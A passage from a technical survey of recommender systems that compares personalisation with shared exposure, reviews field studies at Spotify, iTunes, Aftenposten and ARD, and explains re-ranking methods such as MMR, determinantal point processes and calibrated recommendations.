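| Thriller | Thriller | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Comedy | Musical | 8 | 10 | 18 |

A recommender that ranks films separately for Ana and Ben puts a thriller first for Ana and a musical first for Ben. Both lists are perfectly accurate, yet both people would be better off if they watched the same comedy and could talk about it. The system has to change both lists together, because Ana's benefit falls from 10 to 8 if she alone switches to the comedy. If the conversation were worth less than 2 to each of them, their separate favourites would be the better choice.

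Longer lists don't solve the problem, because even if the system added the comedy to both lists, Ana would still choose the thriller and Ben the musical unless each expected the other to watch the comedy. The limit on how much each person can watch makes variety useful to that person, but it also makes common exposure less likely to lead to a shared experience.

The model of Peng and colleagues has the same gap. Suppose two users each want romance 70% of the time, independently of each other. Because the system can't tell films of the same genre apart, any list of seven romances and three action films serves each user equally well. The model's objective is therefore the same whether the users get the same ten films or lists with no film in common. Even with identical lists, they would choose the same film only 10% of the time if their tastes within each genre were unrelated.

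This example also shows that common exposure can be achieved without reducing ranking utility. When a system's predictions don't distinguish between films for a given user, it can recommend the ones that others are getting. Utility falls when the system can predict that Ana prefers one film and Ben another but shows them both the same one, so better predictions can increase the loss from common exposure. Diverse tastes let a system treat producers fairly with little loss of utility, but they also increase the loss from common exposure, because fewer people get their favourite when everyone receives the same item.

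Ferraro and colleagues' commonality metric captures some of this dependence because it multiplies across users, but it would give the first two rows of the table the same score if all three films belonged to the chosen category.

### Evidence that people value sharing

Good films attract large audiences, so a film's popularity alone doesn't show that people value it more because others have seen it. In *Something to Talk About*, Gilchrist and Sands (2016) separated the effect of shared viewing from that of quality by using unexpected weather on a film's opening weekend, which changes how many people go to the cinema but not how good the film is. They studied 1,381 films released widely in the United States between 2002 and 2012.

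For every 100 extra viewers that the weather brought on the opening weekend, almost 50 more came on the second weekend and almost 30 on the third. Over the following five weekends, the extra viewers outnumbered the original 100. Online searches suggested that most of the effect stayed within the same metropolitan area, as one would expect if people wanted to talk to friends about the film.

Another explanation is that people learn from early viewers whether a film is good. If so, extra early viewers should help good films more than bad ones, and should matter most for films people know little about. Gilchrist and Sands used critics' reviews to measure quality and production budgets to measure prior information, and found neither pattern. They conclude that a preference for shared experience explains part of the effect, but they don't rule out learning.

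Their model gives a rough estimate of this preference. In it, a film's value to a viewer is the sum of the film's quality, the viewer's own taste, and λ times the share of local people who have already seen it. λ also equals the ratio of extra viewers on the second weekend to extra viewers on the first, which is about 0.5. If learning played no part, a film that everyone nearby had seen would gain about half the difference in value between its keenest and least keen potential viewers. Sharing could then outweigh moderate differences in taste. The estimate may not apply to streaming at home, where people often don't know what others have watched.

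### When more sharing makes people worse off

Some goods lose value when others have them. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit call these *exclusivity goods* and give the example of a quiet beach. A music fan who enjoys discovering obscure bands may likewise value a song less if a service recommends it to everyone. Adding up the benefits of sharing therefore requires knowing who values it and for which items.

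A recommender system can also make users more alike when it isn't designed to do so. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) models users who, without recommendations, keep choosing items similar to ones they have enjoyed. Recommendations lead each user to explore more widely, but they also coordinate choices across users, so what different users consume overlaps more. In this model, more diverse consumption does not always make users better off.

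Even when people want to coordinate, showing everyone every post may not be best. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (Chitiva and Hernández, 2026) models a social media platform whose users want to follow their own views but also to act alike. The platform decides who sees which posts, and users don't know how it chooses. Each post provides information about the general mood and its author's views. In some populations, hiding a small minority's posts raises users' total welfare, because those posts lead others to shift their behaviour towards people whose preferences are far from their own. This effect disappears if users don't care about acting alike.

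The result concerns shared behaviour rather than shared culture, and it depends on adding up everyone's welfare. A platform that hid the minority's posts could raise total welfare in this model while leaving commonality for the minority's content close to zero, which would conflict with the goal of cultural citizenship.

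## What personalisation does to diversity and shared consumption in live use

Models can show how recommendations might bring users together or drive them apart, but not which of these happens on a real service. Evidence from live services is mixed. Personalised podcast suggestions made Spotify listeners less alike, but a music recommender gave buyers more in common among users of Apple's iTunes. The two studies differ in many ways, but the choice of baseline explains much of the difference in results. The Spotify study compared personalised suggestions with lists of popular podcasts, while the iTunes study compared recommendations with having none.

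### Personalised podcasts against popular ones

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, report an experiment that Spotify ran for two weeks in spring 2019 on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. The app showed each user a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. For about half of the users, selected at random, a neural network chose the podcasts based on the user's music listening and demographic details. The rest saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their own gender, age band and country. Spotify's only aim with both lists was to get people listening.

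| Outcome | Popular podcasts | Personalised podcasts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who played a podcast | 4.8% | 6.5% | +36.33% |
| Podcast streams per user | 0.077 | 0.099 | +28.90% |
| Individual diversity (entropy of categories, listeners only) | 0.620 | 0.549 | −11.51% |
| Aggregate diversity (how far listeners' category mixes differ) | 0.710 | 0.753 | +5.96% |
| Gini index across the 1,000 most-played podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 | −7% |

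Personalisation attracted more listeners and spread their plays more evenly across podcasts. Each listener heard a narrower range of categories, and what people heard differed more from one listener to another. The extra streams came entirely from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Holtz and colleagues estimate that those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly less.

Personalisation also changed who became a listener, which could explain part of the fall in individual diversity. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either list, and found a similar fall of 11.29%. Across all users, however, average entropy rose by 21.16%. Someone who plays nothing has an entropy of 0, so persuading more people to start listening can raise the average even if every listener's range narrows.

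Category labels may also account for part of the fall. Podcast makers choose their own labels from a set of 13, and the researchers split each play evenly among a podcast's labels. A single play therefore has an entropy of 1.39 if the podcast has four labels and 0 if it has one. Listeners in this experiment averaged only about one and a half streams, so the number of labels on a single podcast could affect a listener's entropy more than whether they played different podcasts. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall came from personalised lists favouring podcasts with fewer labels.

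Their measure of aggregate diversity compares each listener's mix of categories, Γⱼ, with the average mix of all n listeners, Γ̄:

ID = (1/n) Σ [1 − cos(Γⱼ, Γ̄)]², summed over listeners.

The cosine is 1 when two mixes are identical and 0 when they have no category in common, so ID is 0 if all listeners have the same mix. With 13 categories, the formula gives at most about 0.52, when each listener plays only one category and listeners are split evenly across all 13. The reported 0.753 must therefore come from a different calculation, and the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

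ID also ignores which podcasts people played. Two people who follow the same true-crime podcast count as no more alike than two who follow different true-crime podcasts. The experiment therefore does not directly measure how many podcasts listeners had in common. Personalisation almost certainly reduced common exposure on the shelf itself, though, because everyone in the same demographic group of the control condition saw the same ten podcasts.

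Most of the change was on the home screen, where the shelf was. Streams from there rose by 55.75% and aggregate diversity by 14.04%. Streams that began elsewhere in the app, such as in search, rose by 10.47%. Their individual diversity was 3.31% lower, and their aggregate diversity did not change significantly.

### Listeners with broad tastes stay longer

Narrower listening could later offset a gain in streams if it made people leave the service. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, found a pattern consistent with this, though they could not establish the cause. They analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. Their measure places songs close together if they often appear in the same playlists. The closer a user's songs lie to their average position, the narrower the user's tastes.

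The researchers compared "programmed" listening with listening that users directed themselves through search, their own collections or other users' playlists. For the vast majority of users, programmed listening was less diverse. But it included charts and playlists chosen by Spotify's editors as well as algorithmic playlists and radio, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of algorithms. People may also choose a playlist when they want similar music and search when they want something different.

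Anderson and colleagues checked which users who were paying in July 2018 were still active a year later. Among the least active users, those with the narrowest tastes left at a rate 30 percentage points above the service average, and those with the broadest tastes at a rate 5 points above it. Among very active users, the figures were 3 points above and 7 points below. Among the most active free users, those with very broad tastes became subscribers at a rate 38 points above average, compared with 3 points above for those with very narrow tastes.

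These differences are large, and they compare users with similar amounts of listening, but they don't show that a more varied recommender would keep people subscribed. A keen music fan may both explore widely and be willing to pay. Users whose tastes broadened over the year shifted from programmed listening towards their own collections, but a growing interest in music could explain that too. Testing whether more varied recommendations keep people subscribed would mean giving them to some users and following those users for months.

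The study's one randomised experiment instead tested how personalisation affects streaming. For a week, Spotify varied how it chose songs for 540,000 free users who played its playlists of hits from particular decades. Choosing songs by closeness to the user's taste instead of by popularity raised streams by 26% among users with narrow tastes and by 10% among those with broad tastes. Switching from personalised songs to the same popular hits for everyone would therefore lose about 20% of streams among users with narrow tastes, compared with 9% among those with broad tastes.

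### Music buyers who gained a recommender

The iTunes recommender was a free add-on to Apple's music player that suggested music by the six artists most similar to the artist playing. It based similarity mainly on information about the music, with a small weight on patterns in users' behaviour. Users could also visit a website to see what people with similar collections had played.

Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014), in *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, compared people who installed the add-on in March 2007 with people who installed it in May or later. On installation, the add-on copied a dated record of the songs in the user's library, so the researchers could see what the later group had bought from January to April, before it had any recommendations. They matched 858 users from each group on past behaviour, such as the size of their libraries, and compared purchases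 in January and February with those in March and April. "Purchases" include any song added to a library, even if the user downloaded it elsewhere.

| | Early group, before | Early group, after | Later group, before | Later group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs added | 97,226 | 173,088 | 106,431 | 97,553 |
| Pairs of users with an artist in common | 24% | 46% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, with the number of songs held equal | 24% | 35% | 19% | 20% |

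The share of pairs with an artist in common rose by 23 percentage points more than it did in the later group. Hosanagar and colleagues divide this extra rise into a *volume effect*, which comes from buying more music, and a *product-mix effect*, which comes from buying different music with the amount held constant.

Suppose two people choose at random from the same ten artists. If each buys from two artists, the chance that they share at least one is 38%. If each buys from four, the chance rises to 93%, and this increase is a volume effect. If each buys from only two, but recommendations steer both towards the same five artists, the chance is 70%, and the increase from 38% is a product-mix effect.

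To separate the effects of purchase volume and product mix, the researchers drew random samples from the later purchases, each the same size as the earlier total, and recalculated the overlap. It now rose by 10 points instead of 23, so product mix accounted for about 44% of the original rise and volume for the rest.

Holding the number of songs equal does not control for the number of artists, however. Someone who used to buy ten songs by one artist and now buys one song by each of ten artists has ten chances of sharing an artist with another user instead of one. The early group did start buying from more artists per person. Part of the product-mix effect may therefore come from each user buying from a wider range of artists, without users moving towards the same ones. This would also explain how overlap between users could rise while purchases became more evenly spread across artists (the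 Gini index fell from 0.906 to 0.877).

Users also remained very different from one another. On a scale where 0 means no artists in common and 1 means identical proportions of each artist, the average similarity between two users rose from 0.010 to 0.016. Users in different taste clusters became more similar too, even with the number of songs held equal.

The main weakness of the study is that users chose when to install the add-on, so a new enthusiasm for music may explain both the installation and the convergence. This explanation is less likely because the early group was not already converging between January and February, and members of the later group also converged after installing the add-on in May.

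The checks don't remove every problem. About half of the early group uninstalled the add-on, and the researchers excluded them. If those users behaved like people without recommendations, the product-mix effect on the share of pairs falls from 10 points to 4. The records also differed, because the add-on reported the early group's new songs as users added them, while the researchers reconstructed the later group's purchases from its libraries. If the library records omitted songs that users had since deleted, part of the apparent jump in volume would reflect more complete recording.

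### How the baseline changes the answer

The same personalised recommender can raise or lower overlap depending on what it replaces. Take the earlier catalogue of two dramas (D1, D2), two comedies (C1, C2) and two documentaries (F1, F2), with three users who watch two films each:

| Source of the choices | Films for users 1, 2 and 3 | Average number of films two users share |
|---|---|---|
| Users' own habits | D1, D2; C1, C2; F1, F2 | 0 |
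| Personalised recommendations | D1, C1; C1, F1; F1, D1 | 1 |
| One popular list | D1, C1 for everyone | 2 |

Personalisation brings people together compared with their own habits, but fragments them compared with the popular list. The first comparison is roughly that of the iTunes study, and the second that of the Spotify study.

Whether personalisation narrows or widens what one person consumes also depends on the baseline. A list of podcasts popular with a whole age group probably contains some news, comedy and crime, so a list based on one person's tastes will tend to be narrower. Someone with no recommendations may keep returning to the same few artists, so even suggestions of similar artists can widen their range.

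Two other field experiments that Holtz and colleagues discuss fit this pattern. In Lee and Hosanagar's experiment, introducing a recommender lowered aggregate diversity, while individual diversity stayed the same or rose. In Claussen and co-authors' comparison of an algorithm with an editor on a news site, personalisation lowered individual diversity. Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Lee and Hosanagar's partly because earlier work measured how evenly sales were spread across products, while they measured categories. But the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because the podcast experiment's Gini index, which measures evenness across individual podcasts, also showed a more even spread under personalisation.

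The iTunes add-on responded mainly to the artist currently playing, so two people who played the same artist got the same suggestions. Spotify's network used each person's listening history, which gives fewer people the same list. A cleaner test would compare both kinds of recommender on one service with a list of popular items and with no recommendations, and count the items that users share.

### A fifth of the ranking score at Aftenposten

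The Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten tested personalisation against a ranking that was the same for every reader. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran for 34 days from the end of November 2023 with about 58,000 subscribers reading on their phones. In the shared ranking, half of an article's score came from its popularity, a quarter from its recency, adjusted for the news value that journalists gave it, and a quarter from how often readers had clicked it. In the personalised version, these three parts made up 80% of the score, and a matrix factorisation model of each reader's tastes made up the other 20%.

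In both versions, editors manually placed the first four articles and another three or four further down. They also decided which articles the algorithm could choose from.

| Outcome | Shared ranking | With 20% personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per article seen | 0.524 | 0.601 |
| Articles seen per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Clicks per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Different articles shown per day | 142 | 245 |
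| Different articles clicked per day | 128 | 229 |
| Gini index across sections, articles shown | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Gini index across sections, clicks | 0.552 | 0.542 |
| Average share of a reader's clicks on popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |

The click rate rose by 14.6%, but mostly because readers saw fewer articles. Clicks per reader rose by only about 1%. Holzleitner and colleagues interpret this as saving effort, since readers scrolled less to find something to read. Less scrolling also gives readers fewer chances to notice headlines outside their usual interests, which matters if the goal is exposure and not just reading.

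Total clicks barely changed, but readers as a group clicked 229 different articles a day instead of 128. The researchers also report a 44% fall in the average popularity of clicked articles. This restates the same increase, because they calculate average popularity as total clicks divided by the number of different articles clicked.

Holzleitner and colleagues expect the more even spread across sections to lead to a better-informed readership in the long term. The section figures don't establish this, because they pool all readers' clicks, and the total can be even while each person reads narrowly. Holtz and colleagues found this pattern in podcasts, where listening was more evenly spread overall but less varied for each listener. Aftenposten's trial would have needed a per-reader measure of diversity, such as entropy, to rule out the same pattern.

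### Five groups at ARD

ARD, Germany's largest public service media provider, tested three personalised models against two baselines on its video platform. Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, analysed two weeks of use by 109,318 registered users in spring 2025. Each personalised model served 30% of users. The baselines served 5% each, one with random selections from an editor-curated list and the other with random programmes from everything available to recommend.

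| Measure | Random | Editors' list | Autoencoder | Matrix factorisation | Item-based nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG in the offline test | – | – | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.094 |
| Click rate | 0.95% | 1.20% | 3.60% | 3.60% | 3.87% |
| Average share of a programme watched | 36.8% | 32.7% | 44.7% | 45.3% | 49.7% |
| Coverage of the available programmes | 100% | 3.6% | 74.4% | 70.4% | 78.6% |
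| Variety within a list (higher is more varied) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Recommendations from the most popular 2% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 84.2% | 80.8% | 79.4% |

The autoencoder had the best NDCG in the offline test, by about 5%, but live users watched a significantly larger share of each programme when the recommendations came from item-based nearest neighbours, the simplest of the three models. The effect was modest, and click rates did not differ significantly between the models. Nearest neighbours also took 14 minutes to train, compared with almost four hours for the autoencoder.

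Hauck and colleagues count coverage, variety and low popularity as measures of public value. Nearest neighbours had the highest coverage and lowest popularity of the personalised models, so the researchers found no conflict between engagement and those two measures. The nearest-neighbour lists were the least varied, but the three models were close.

Here too, the conclusion depends on the comparison group. Among the three personalised models, engagement and coverage rose together. Including the random group reveals a steep trade-off, because random selection scored best on all three public value measures but had only about a quarter of nearest neighbours' click rate. The comparison among personalised models is more useful to a broadcaster choosing between them, while the comparison with random selection better shows how much pursuing one goal to the extreme reduces the other.

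The trial is weak evidence about how algorithms compare with editors, because ARD never updated the editors' list during the two weeks and each user received a random part of it. Editors would normally respond to events and choose which programmes to put together.

### What readers and viewers had in common

Neither publisher reported how many articles or programmes two users had in common. Holzleitner and colleagues write that editorial rules, together with their form of personalisation, preserve a "shared reality" among readers, but none of their measures tests this. The Gini index across sections, the number of different articles clicked and the share of popular articles describe the readership as a whole.

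The published totals allow only rough estimates of how much the overlap between readers fell. If readers had spread their clicks evenly over the articles clicked each day, the move from 128 articles to 229 would have cut the average number that two readers had in common by about 43%. But the additional articles may have received only a few clicks each. If popular articles lost clicks only in line with the fall from 87.6% to 84.0%, and kept the same shares relative to one another, the overlap would have fallen by about 6%. These estimates are too far apart to show whether 20% personalisation seriously reduces common exposure. Aftenposten could settle the question by calculating the Jaccard overlap between pairs of readers from its logs.

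Even that figure would understate shared reading if it used the trial's data, because the researchers left out the articles that editors placed by hand, including those in the top four positions on every reader's page. A newspaper can personalise the rest of the page heavily and still give all its readers the same lead stories. The trial could have shown how much of the shared reading came from those positions.

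At ARD, the usual public value measures may hide the main strength of the editors' list, which is common exposure. The list's coverage of 3.6% was by far the worst, and 98% of its recommendations were already popular, but both features help common exposure. If two users received equally long lists drawn at random from 3.6% of the programmes, they would share about 28 times as many recommendations as if the lists were drawn from all of them. Such a concentrated list scores badly on coverage whether its programmes are of public importance or merely popular.

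Measuring the overlap between two users' recommendation lists would miss much of what people consume. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined six months of logs from a mobile news app. On days when a user had a logged recommendation list, 11.29% of their clicks were on articles from that list, compared with 9.13% expected from a comparable pool of that day's recommended articles. Readers also reached articles through headlines, category pages, notifications and other routes. The logs don't record whether a recommendation came before the click, so the recommender may not have caused even the clicks that matched.

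Park also found that comparing exposure with consumption can mislead because people click far fewer articles than a recommender lists, so their clicks will usually cover fewer categories even if they choose at random. Hosanagar and colleagues had to separate volume from product mix for the same reason. The gap in diversity shrank when Park compared equal numbers of recommended and clicked articles, but among the 251 users with enough data, clicks were still more concentrated in a few categories than recommendations were. ARD's coverage, variety and popularity scores describe what the system recommended, so they may overstate the range of what people watched.

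### Feedback loops

A recommender learns from behaviour that its own suggestions helped to shape. If it shows someone more thrillers, that person will probably watch more thrillers, and the next version of the model will infer a stronger taste for them. Trials of two weeks or a month give this *feedback loop* little time to develop. It could not develop in Spotify's podcast experiment because the lists stayed fixed throughout.

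The differences between the two groups of Spotify users shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared. This suggests that two weeks of personalised suggestions did not permanently change what people wanted. The later data are less informative because Spotify gave the personalised shelf to all users in late May, leaving no group without it for comparison.

Simulations can run for longer. The one by Yang and colleagues, cited earlier for its use of Jaccard similarity, ran for 15 rounds. In each round, a language model played each shopper and picked one of five recommended products, using the shopper's profile, recent choices and periodic summaries of past behaviour. The researchers then added each choice to the shopper's history and retrained the recommender on all the updated histories.

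One question is whether *generative recommenders* behave differently from conventional ones. A conventional recommender gives each item a score. A generative recommender represents each item as a short sequence of codes and produces a recommendation one code at a time, much as a language model produces words. Related items can share codes, so a change in one code's probability can affect a group of items.

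| Recommender | Type | Overlap after 15 rounds, office products | Overlap after 15 rounds, toys and games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | conventional | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | conventional | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | generative | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | generative | 0.064 | 0.057 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally make users less alike than conventional ones do. The office results support this, but the toy results are mixed. TIGER had the least overlap on toys and OneRec had the most, after peaking at 0.103 in the fourth round. The study tested two systems of each type on two product ranges, so differences between individual systems could easily be mistaken for differences between the types.

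Codes based on which products people bought together led to more narrowing than codes based on the products' descriptions, perhaps because buying patterns carry popularity bias into the codes. Larger versions of OneRec kept a wider range of codes in use than smaller versions.

The variety of categories in each shopper's list fell over the 15 rounds in almost every case. The exception was OneRec on the finer categories of toys, where variety stayed at about one and a half times its first-round level. Yang and colleagues plot each recommender relative to its own first round, so a system that starts with narrow lists can look better than one that starts with varied lists and loses some variety. The simulation also doesn't include shoppers who get no recommendations or who see only bestsellers, so it can compare recommenders with each other but can't show whether any of them leaves people more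 alike than they would otherwise be.

The simulated feedback loop is also more closed than a real one. Every shopper must choose one of the five recommended products in every round and never finds anything through search, friends or advertising, so all the new training data come from the recommender's own suggestions. In the news app Park studied, most clicks were on articles outside the logged list. Such choices give a real system data from outside its own suggestions, which probably slows any narrowing.

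The findings of the office simulation and the podcast experiment on common exposure seem to conflict, but both can be true of the same service. In the simulation, repeated retraining pushed users of conventional recommenders towards the same products, while personalisation on Spotify made listeners' mixes of podcast categories less alike. A personalised recommender could give its users less in common than a list of popular items would, and still make them more alike with each round of retraining.

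## Re-ranking a personalised list to raise diversity or common exposure

A service can give its users more variety, or more in common, without replacing its recommender, by reordering the list that the recommender produces. This is known as *re-ranking*. In the standard set-up, described in *Finding the Right Balance* (2026), the recommender supplies a list of candidates for each user, and a second algorithm picks a shorter list from them, balancing each item's relevance against what it adds to the list's diversity.

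Re-ranking works with any recommender that scores items, and the recommender needs no retraining. It can also target a property of the whole list, such as its mix of genres, which is hard to train most recommenders for because they learn to score items singly or in pairs. A re-ranker usually has a single weight that controls how strongly it changes the list. In the two re-rankers that *QD-Rec* (2026) uses as baselines, setting this weight to one extreme gives back the original list exactly. Editors could also change the goal quickly, for example by choosing a new category of films in the morning and seeing it in users' lists by the afternoon.

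### Maximal marginal relevance

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed *maximal marginal relevance*, or MMR, to reduce repetition in search results. At each step, MMR adds the remaining item i with the highest value of

λ × rel(i) − (1−λ) × (the highest similarity between i and any item already in the list).

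Suppose a film list already has one thriller, and the next place could go to another thriller or to a comedy:

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to the first thriller | Value with λ at 0.9 | Value with λ at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second thriller | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Comedy | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

The thriller wins when λ is 0.9, and the comedy wins when λ is 0.7. With λ at 1, MMR sorts by relevance alone.

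MMR takes little computation. If the algorithm stores each candidate's highest similarity to any item already picked, it only has to compare the remaining candidates with the newest item at each step. Picking N items from M candidates therefore takes about N × M comparisons.

Carbonell and Goldstein wanted users to set λ themselves, starting at about 0.3 to survey a subject and moving to about 0.7 to focus on part of it. In a pilot with five students, four chose MMR over ordinary ranking for a search task. Recommender services usually set this weight for their users.

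The effect of a given setting of λ depends on the scale of the recommender's relevance scores. If the scores in the table were five times as large, the thriller would win even with λ at 0.7. *FedFlex* (2025) reports that MMR introduced many more new genres into the lists of a recommender that kept its scores in a narrow range than into those of one that sometimes gave individual titles very high scores.

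### Determinantal point processes

MMR compares items only in pairs, so it can miss that several items together already cover what a new one offers. A *determinantal point process*, or DPP, takes account of the whole set. It is a probability model, first used in physics for particles that repel each other, and it favours sets of dissimilar items. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, adapted it to re-ranking with the objective

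θ × (sum of the items' relevance) + (1−θ) × log det(S).

S is the table of similarities between the items in the list, and det(S) is its determinant. If we represent each item as an arrow of length 1, the determinant is the square of the volume the arrows span. It is 1 when the items have nothing in common and 0 when some item is a combination of the others.

At each step, the algorithm adds the item with the highest value of θ × rel(i) + (1−θ) × log d², where d² measures how much of the item the list doesn't yet cover. When the list has one item, d² is 1 minus the square of the candidate's similarity to that item, so it is 0.36 for the second thriller and 0.99 for the comedy. If θ is 0.7, the thriller's value is 0.25 and the comedy's is 0.42.

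MMR and the DPP differ on longer lists. Suppose a list has a romance and a comedy with nothing in common. A romantic comedy has a similarity of 0.71 to each, while a romantic western has a similarity of 0.71 to the romance and 0 to the comedy. MMR uses only the highest similarity, so it penalises the romantic comedy and the western equally. Under the DPP, d² is 0.5 for the western and 0 for the romantic comedy, because the romantic comedy is a combination of the two films already on the list.

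Finding the best set of items under this objective is too slow for large catalogues, so services add one item at a time. Chen and colleagues made this practical by updating earlier calculations instead of recomputing each determinant. Picking N items from M candidates then takes time proportional to N² × M. In their tests on a laptop, choosing 20 items from a typical pool of 700 to 800 took about 0.75 milliseconds, compared with 0.23 for MMR. For long lists, they offer a version that requires variety only among nearby items. With 100 items and a window of ten, it takes roughly a tenth of the time as the full version does.

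Some diversity made the recommendations more accurate. Chen and colleagues hid one film per user in Netflix data and averaged 1 divided by the hidden film's position. This score was highest with θ at about 0.7, not at 1. Sorting films by their true probability of being the hidden one would give the highest expected score, so the relevance scores must have been imperfect. They were sums of similarities to everything the user had watched, which probably overstated the user's main interest.

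In a four-week live trial on a film service, users shown DPP lists watched 1.33% more titles than users shown lists sorted by relevance, and users shown MMR lists watched 0.84% more. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error, and they had tuned the DPP's weight beforehand. The trial shows that a carefully chosen amount of variety can be compatible with engagement, but not how much viewing a service would lose by adding more.

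### Calibrated re-ranking

Neither method aims for any particular mix of genres. Harald Steck's 2018 paper *Calibrated Recommendations* proposes choosing the list that maximises

(1−λ) × (sum of the items' relevance) − λ × KL(p‖q),

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the genre mix of the user's history, p, with that of the list, q. Here a higher λ moves the list further from the original, the reverse of MMR.

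If a user's history is 70% drama and 30% comedy and the list so far has one drama, adding another drama with a relevance of 0.8 would leave the divergence at 1.64, while adding a comedy with a relevance of 0.6 would lower it to 0.12. The drama adds more to the objective when λ is 0.1 (0.56 against 0.53), but the comedy adds more when λ is 0.5 (0.24 against −0.42). Each step recalculates the genre mix for every remaining candidate, so building the list takes roughly N × M × the number of genres operations.

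Steck's example suggests that a little calibration reduces accuracy only slightly. In MovieLens data, users were about 2.1 times as likely to play the top film in a genre as the tenth. For someone who watches 70% romance and 30% action, the tenth romance is slightly more likely to be played than the top action film (0.7/2.1 is 0.33, against 0.30), so the most accurate list of ten has only romances. Replacing the last romance with the top action film lowers that position's chance of being played by only 10%. Each further replacement reduces accuracy more, because it swaps a better romance for a weaker action film.

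Adding one item at a time doesn't always produce the best list. Steck argues that the result reaches at least 63% of the optimum. *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* (2022) shows that this guarantee can fail when higher positions count for more, because the method can produce a list with a negative score even when a list with a positive score exists. In *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention*, Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2023) prove that the method reaches at least two-thirds of the optimum with a different measure of mismatch and one genre per item. *ExCalibR* (2023) instead solves the problem exactly and reports much better trade-offs between calibration and relevance.

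Calibrating to a user's history can't introduce new genres, but Steck also describes a version that blends the history with a second target mix. If editors set that second mix to half documentaries and gave it a weight of 20%, the target for every user would include at least 10% documentaries, or one item in a list of ten. Calibrated re-ranking could then raise commonality as well as individual diversity.

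The only live experiment covered in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a 2025 survey by da Silva and Jannach, calibrated lists to each user's taste for popular or less popular items. This promoted less popular items without lowering the click rate. The survey also warns that the line between "popular" and "less popular" can be set so that the lists barely change, in which case recommendation utility can fall only slightly.

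### How much accuracy re-ranking costs

Recent offline tests found losses from about 1% to more than a quarter of NDCG. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PreferRec*, applied three re-rankers to candidates from GRU4Rec, a neural network that predicts a user's next choice from earlier ones. The third re-ranker, sliding spectrum decomposition (SSD), seeks variety within the part of the list that a user sees at once. The table gives NDCG for lists of ten:

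| Dataset | GRU4Rec alone | With MMR | With DPP | With SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.500 | 0.494 (−1%) | 0.455 (−9%) | 0.403 (−19%) |
| Groceries | 0.294 | 0.287 (−2%) | 0.225 (−23%) | 0.239 (−19%) |
| Beauty products | 0.270 | 0.261 (−3%) | 0.193 (−28%) | 0.221 (−18%) |

The gains in diversity that came with these losses varied. Film lists covered an average of 9.2 of the 18 genres, and MMR and the DPP raised this only to 9.5 and 9.7. Grocery lists covered only 1.4 of 153 categories, and all three methods raised this to about 2.2. MMR's 2% loss of accuracy on groceries was therefore worthwhile, while the DPP lost far more accuracy without adding more variety than MMR.

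The comparison doesn't establish that MMR is better, because Zhou and colleagues report one setting for each method, and a different weight might have made the DPP's losses much smaller. When Chen and colleagues varied the weights of both methods, the DPP had the better trade-off.

SSD's losses may also be smaller than they look. On films, the hidden item was still in the top ten for 76.1% of users, compared with 76.5% before re-ranking, so SSD mostly moved the item down the list instead of removing it. A user who looks through all ten films would lose almost nothing, though one who stops after two or three could lose a lot.

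*FedFlex* tested MMR on recommendations of Netflix titles and measured clicks. Click rate, precision and NDCG were all lower with MMR for both recommenders. MMR also added little variety, as intra-list distance rose slightly for one recommender and stayed about the same for the other. The test was small, with each system recommending only 35 to 58 different titles, but its result differs from the gain in Chen and colleagues' trial, which suggests that the effect on engagement depends on the service and setting.

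Re-ranking for one kind of diversity can reduce another. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) tested MMR on a neural news recommender. The average distance between articles rose from 0.05 to 0.40 for emotional tone and from 0.52 to 0.72 for the political parties they mentioned, but fell from 0.74 to 0.68 for news category. Fragmentation also fell, from 0.87 to 0.83, so readers' lists had slightly more in common, possibly because few articles had the tone or mentioned the party that most lists lacked, and MMR gave the same ones to many readers.

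### Interleaved promotion

Any gain in common exposure from MMR is a side effect. Ferraro and colleagues designed a re-ranker specifically to raise commonality. For each user, their *interleaved promotion* algorithm works as follows:

1. It sorts the films in each chosen category by their place in the user's personal list.
2. It builds a promoted list by taking the user's best-ranked remaining film from each category in turn. A film that belongs to several categories counts for all of them in that round.
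3. It fills each position in the final list from the personal list with probability p, and from the promoted list otherwise. It skips films that it has already used.

Suppose the categories are West African films and films by women, and a user's personal list is X1, X2, W1, X3, A1, X4, W2, AW. W1 and W2 are by women, A1 is West African, AW is both, and the X films are in neither category. The first round promotes A1 and W1. The second promotes only AW, which counts for both categories, and the third promotes W2. The promoted list is A1, W1, AW, W2.

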